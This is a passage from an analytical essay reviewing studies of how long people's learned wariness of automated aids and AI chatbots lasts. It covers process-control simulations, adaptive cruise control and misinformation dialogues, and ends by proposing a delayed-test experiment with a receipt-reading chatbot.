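People can know that a system may fail and still not watch it. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system, and analysed the results of 23. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During an hour of training, half of the students also saw it miss two of ten faults, while the other half saw it catch all ten.

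In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80% overlooked that fault too, compared with 18% of those who had seen failures in training. The first group had heard the warning that same day, so they almost certainly remembered it but didn't act on it.

When the aid missed another fault later in the test, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second overlooked it. The first group had apparently learned as much from one failure during the test as the second had from its training. The groups were tiny (18% is two students out of 11), but the result matters for planning delayed tests. If people can see the aid fail during the test, only their response to the first failure shows what they kept from training, because seeing that failure gives the untrained group some training too.

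The training also had a narrow effect. Students who had seen the aid miss faults looked at the system's readings more often while no alarm was sounding, but they did not check the aid's diagnoses any more thoroughly than the other students. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of all students ordered the wrong repair. A fifth of those had looked at every reading needed to tell that the diagnosis was wrong.

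Bahner and colleagues ran the training and the test in one session, so they could not measure forgetting. In another experiment, 45 people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process-control system and took a three-hour test a week later. During training, the system's automatic repair function always worked for some people, misdiagnosed faults for others, and missed faults for the rest. The test included both kinds of failure for everyone. People who had trained with missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis, so the training seems to have been as specific to one kind of failure after a week as it was on the same day.

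The three kinds of training had also left people with different levels of trust in the system. These differences disappeared during the test, not in the week before it, so the failures everyone saw during the test are a more likely cause than forgetting. A related experiment supports this explanation. Forty people trained with a system that was right either always or half the time, then worked with one that was right either always or 60% of the time. The training had no strong effect on their performance, but the less reliable system lowered it whichever system they had trained with.

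*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency to go along with an aid's mistakes. The students' response to the wrong diagnosis fits that conclusion. But training cut errors from missed alarms by about three quarters, at least for an afternoon, so the review is too pessimistic about those errors.

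### Six months with a new car

Some of the longest studies of people using an automated system are about adaptive cruise control, which holds a car at a set speed and slows it down behind other vehicles. It can fail to detect motorcycles, stopped cars and objects in the road, so drivers have to know when to take over.

*An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models...* (Carney, Gaspar and colleagues, 2022) recruited 39 people who had just bought their first car with this feature. Over six months, 37 of them took the same 23-question test six times. Their average score rose from 68.6% to 74.9%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Their confidence in their answers rose from 70.6% to 84.1%, which is very unlikely to be chance. The evidence that their confidence grew is much stronger than the evidence that their knowledge did. The final nine-point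 gap between confidence and score doesn't measure overconfidence, because the two percentages are on different scales and a driver with no confidence at all still counts as 25% confident.

Twelve of the owners finished with fairly low scores and high confidence. Since the start, their scores had fallen by 3.6 points and their confidence had risen by 18.5. But the researchers grouped owners by their final scores and confidence, and people selected for finishing with low scores and high confidence will tend to show falling scores and rising confidence even if every change was random.

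After the six months, 27 owners drove in a simulator and met situations that the cruise control could not handle, such as a slow motorcycle ahead. Their test scores did not predict how quickly they reacted. Carney, Gaspar and Horrey also compared them with drivers from an earlier study, whom the team had screened and trained to understand the system well. The trained drivers scored higher and reacted faster to the motorcycle, but the owners were about as quick when a vehicle ahead drifted to the edge of the lane. Six months of ordinary driving did not match the training, which *Longer-term exposure vs training* describes as short but extensive. Some of the advantage may come from the screening, and the comparison would be fairer if the trained drivers had also had six months to forget.

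Drivers seem to learn faster when they meet difficult situations early. In a study from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, drivers with ordinary exposure to a system took until their fourth session to understand it as well as drivers with enhanced exposure did after one.

Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, had 15 newcomers to adaptive cruise control (ACC) drive the same route ten times over two months. In Carney and colleagues' summary, the drivers improved steeply in the first session and levelled off after the fifth, with no later decline, but they seemed less aware of limitations they had not observed for themselves. The drivers kept using the system throughout, so their later scores mix memory with new learning, except on failures they never met. Driving refreshes what people know about everyday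 situations, but not warnings about rare ones. Drivers need those warnings most, since they would soon find out about the common situations anyway.

False warnings may fade in the same way. In *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave 51 people one of three descriptions of a cruise control before they drove with it in a simulator three times within six weeks. One description was realistic, one left out the possible failures, and one added failures that never happened. Drivers who read the third were much like the office manager after the update. Carney and colleagues list this study among several in which people's understanding became more realistic with experience, whatever they had believed at first. But those drivers had to keep using the system for the experiment, while the manager has stopped giving the chatbot receipts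 and so never sees it get one right.

### Four weeks of talking about fake news

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, recruited 105 adults in the United States and Britain for three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot, which searched the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged four new items alone. Twenty-eight people dropped out and the researchers excluded ten more for failing attention checks, which left 67.

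Talking to the chatbot raised participants' accuracy on the items they discussed by an average of 21 percentage points. But their accuracy on the new items at the end of each session was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0.

The first judgments of each session are a better measure of lasting skill, because participants had gone two weeks without the chatbot. Accuracy on these judgments fell by 6.8 points from week 0 to week 4. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so the conversations probably didn't teach people much about spotting fakes, unless the later items were harder.

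It is much less clear that the chatbot made people worse. Everyone in the study used it, so we don't know how their accuracy would have changed over four weeks of judging news items without it. People may have got bored or seen more convincing fakes. Rani and colleagues point out that accuracy fell more steeply just after people had used the chatbot than at the start of sessions, and suggest short-term dependence or tiredness as the cause. But the two falls differ by 8.5 points, with a standard error of about 6 points if they are treated as independent, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

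The fall at the end of sessions was almost entirely on fake items. Participants did not get better at recognising real items, as they should have if they had simply become readier to believe the news. They seem to have become worse at telling real items from fake ones, for whatever reason.

The study doesn't measure whether people learned when to rely on the chatbot. Rani and colleagues first tested the chatbot on 55 items and removed the six it got wrong, so participants had no wrong verdicts to reject. Participants changed their minds in 81% of conversations when they started out wrong and in about 1% when they started out right. Someone who believed everything the chatbot concluded would have done at least as well. The final items involved no advice, so they tested people's own skill, not their use of an AI. Participants also expressed agreement with the chatbot more often as the weeks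 passed. The researchers link this to over-reliance, but people who were well calibrated to a chatbot that kept being right would also agree with it more often.

If anything, participants in the study learned from too good a track record. The chatbot had answered 49 of the original 55 unfiltered items correctly (89%). Anyone who concluded from their sessions that it never made mistakes would have overestimated its accuracy on those items by 11 percentage points.

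Losing skill would still affect reliance, because people who can't spot fakes themselves will miss more of an AI's errors and have more reason to follow it.

### Other tests after a delay

Four more studies from 2026 retested people some time after they had used an AI. The studies concern memory, beliefs and attitudes, but they show how easily researchers could misread a delayed test of reliance.

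In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 people did programming tasks with an AI's help and 26 did them without. In a quiz straight afterwards, the AI group scored 41% and the other group 53%. The gap was the same in a second quiz two days later. A researcher who gave only the second quiz might have concluded that people forget faster after working with an AI, when the AI group had learned less in the first place.

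A gap between groups can also close without anyone forgetting. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which some people talked with an AI about a misconception and others had a neutral conversation with one. Over two months, the first group's advantage shrank by 15.8 points, but about 62% of that came from a change in the comparison group. After two months, 88% of the first group and 80% of the second were still taking part. If the people who leave learned the least, the group that loses more of them will look better than it should.

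*Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos* (2026) followed viewers for three weeks and found that they were still more accurate than before they watched. One group's scores rose after two weeks and fell back a week later, but the researchers had no control scores to compare with this change because they did not follow up the control group. The later tests also repeated the same ten items, which viewers may have remembered. The average gain lasted, but a viewer's early gain did not significantly predict how that viewer would do after three weeks.

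The clearest lasting effect comes from *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), which had 400 participants and did follow up its comparison group. A reflective conversation with an AI increased people's intellectual humility (roughly, their readiness to accept that they might be wrong), and the effect was just as large 14 days later. How this would affect reliance is unclear, because people who doubt themselves more may check an AI's answers more carefully or accept them more readily.

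How long a lesson lasts may depend on what it teaches. Trattner reports that the effects of correcting false claims and of general training against misinformation faded within weeks or months in the studies that measured this. But rules for assessing claims about medical treatments, taught in school lessons or by podcast, still helped people a year later. If lessons about AI work the same way, the rule "compare the total with the photograph" will outlast the lesson "the chatbot gets half of receipts wrong". The rule would also have helped the manager after the June update.

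Excluding the studies of drivers, seven studies tested people again two days to two months later, including the process-control experiment and Dreyfuss and Raux's work with the parenting chatbot Dewey. Only three of the seven recorded what people later did with an AI or automated aid. Rani and colleagues recorded how people responded to their chatbot, but gave them no bad verdicts to reject. Dreyfuss and Raux counted how many parents used Dewey in the three weeks after seeing its mistakes, but not whether those parents followed its good answers and ignored its bad ones. Only the process-control experiment, with 45 people and a one-week delay, tested how people handled an aid's errors. That is very little evidence about how long calibration lasts, and it comes from people running a simulated control system rather than using a chatbot.

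### An experiment that would settle more

A better experiment would train some people by letting them see the chatbot misread receipts, while others spent the same time using it without seeing those errors. Half of each group would take a test that day and the other half a month later. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a plan for a related study, says different people should take each test because taking the first would give them extra practice for the second. It suggests a delay of 7 to 14 days but says one week is too short to establish effects lasting months.

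In each test, participants would read a receipt, see the chatbot's reading, and give a final answer. Some receipts would resemble those in training, and others would differ, such as handwritten ones or ones in a foreign currency. The chatbot would be right on some of each kind and wrong on others, so researchers could separately count how often people accepted correct readings and rejected wrong ones. Researchers would withhold the correct answers during the test, since Bahner and colleagues' students needed only one failure to catch up. Participants would also estimate how often the chatbot was right on each kind of receipt, to show what they remembered.

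Some of the people who came back after a month would get an updated chatbot that no longer misread the receipts the old version did. The table shows what trained people might do with those receipts.

| A month after training, the person | With the old chatbot | With the updated chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Remembers the weakness and acts on it | Rejects wrong readings | Rejects right readings |
| Remembers the weakness but ignores it | Accepts wrong readings | Accepts right readings |
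| Has forgotten the weakness | Accepts wrong readings | Accepts right readings |
| Checks each reading against the photograph | Rejects wrong readings | Accepts right readings |

Researchers could not tell whether a person was checking readings or rejecting every one out of habit if they tested only with the old chatbot. They would also need to ask what people remember, to distinguish those who have forgotten the weakness from those who ignore it.

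The experiment would have to be large. Suppose training raises the share of wrong readings people reject from 40% to 60%, and half of this gain fades in a month. If each person saw only one wrong reading, researchers would need about 760 people in each of the four main groups for an 80% chance of detecting the fading. If 36% of participants dropped out, as in the study by Rani and colleagues, they would have to recruit about 1,200 people for each group due back after a month. Showing each person several wrong readings would reduce these numbers.

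Researchers could also tell half of the people with the updated chatbot that the developer had changed it, without saying how, and offer everyone a few receipts with known answers to test it on first. If the people told about the change were more likely to test the chatbot, and then stopped rejecting correct readings, a simple notice with each update would prevent much of the harm from outdated lessons.
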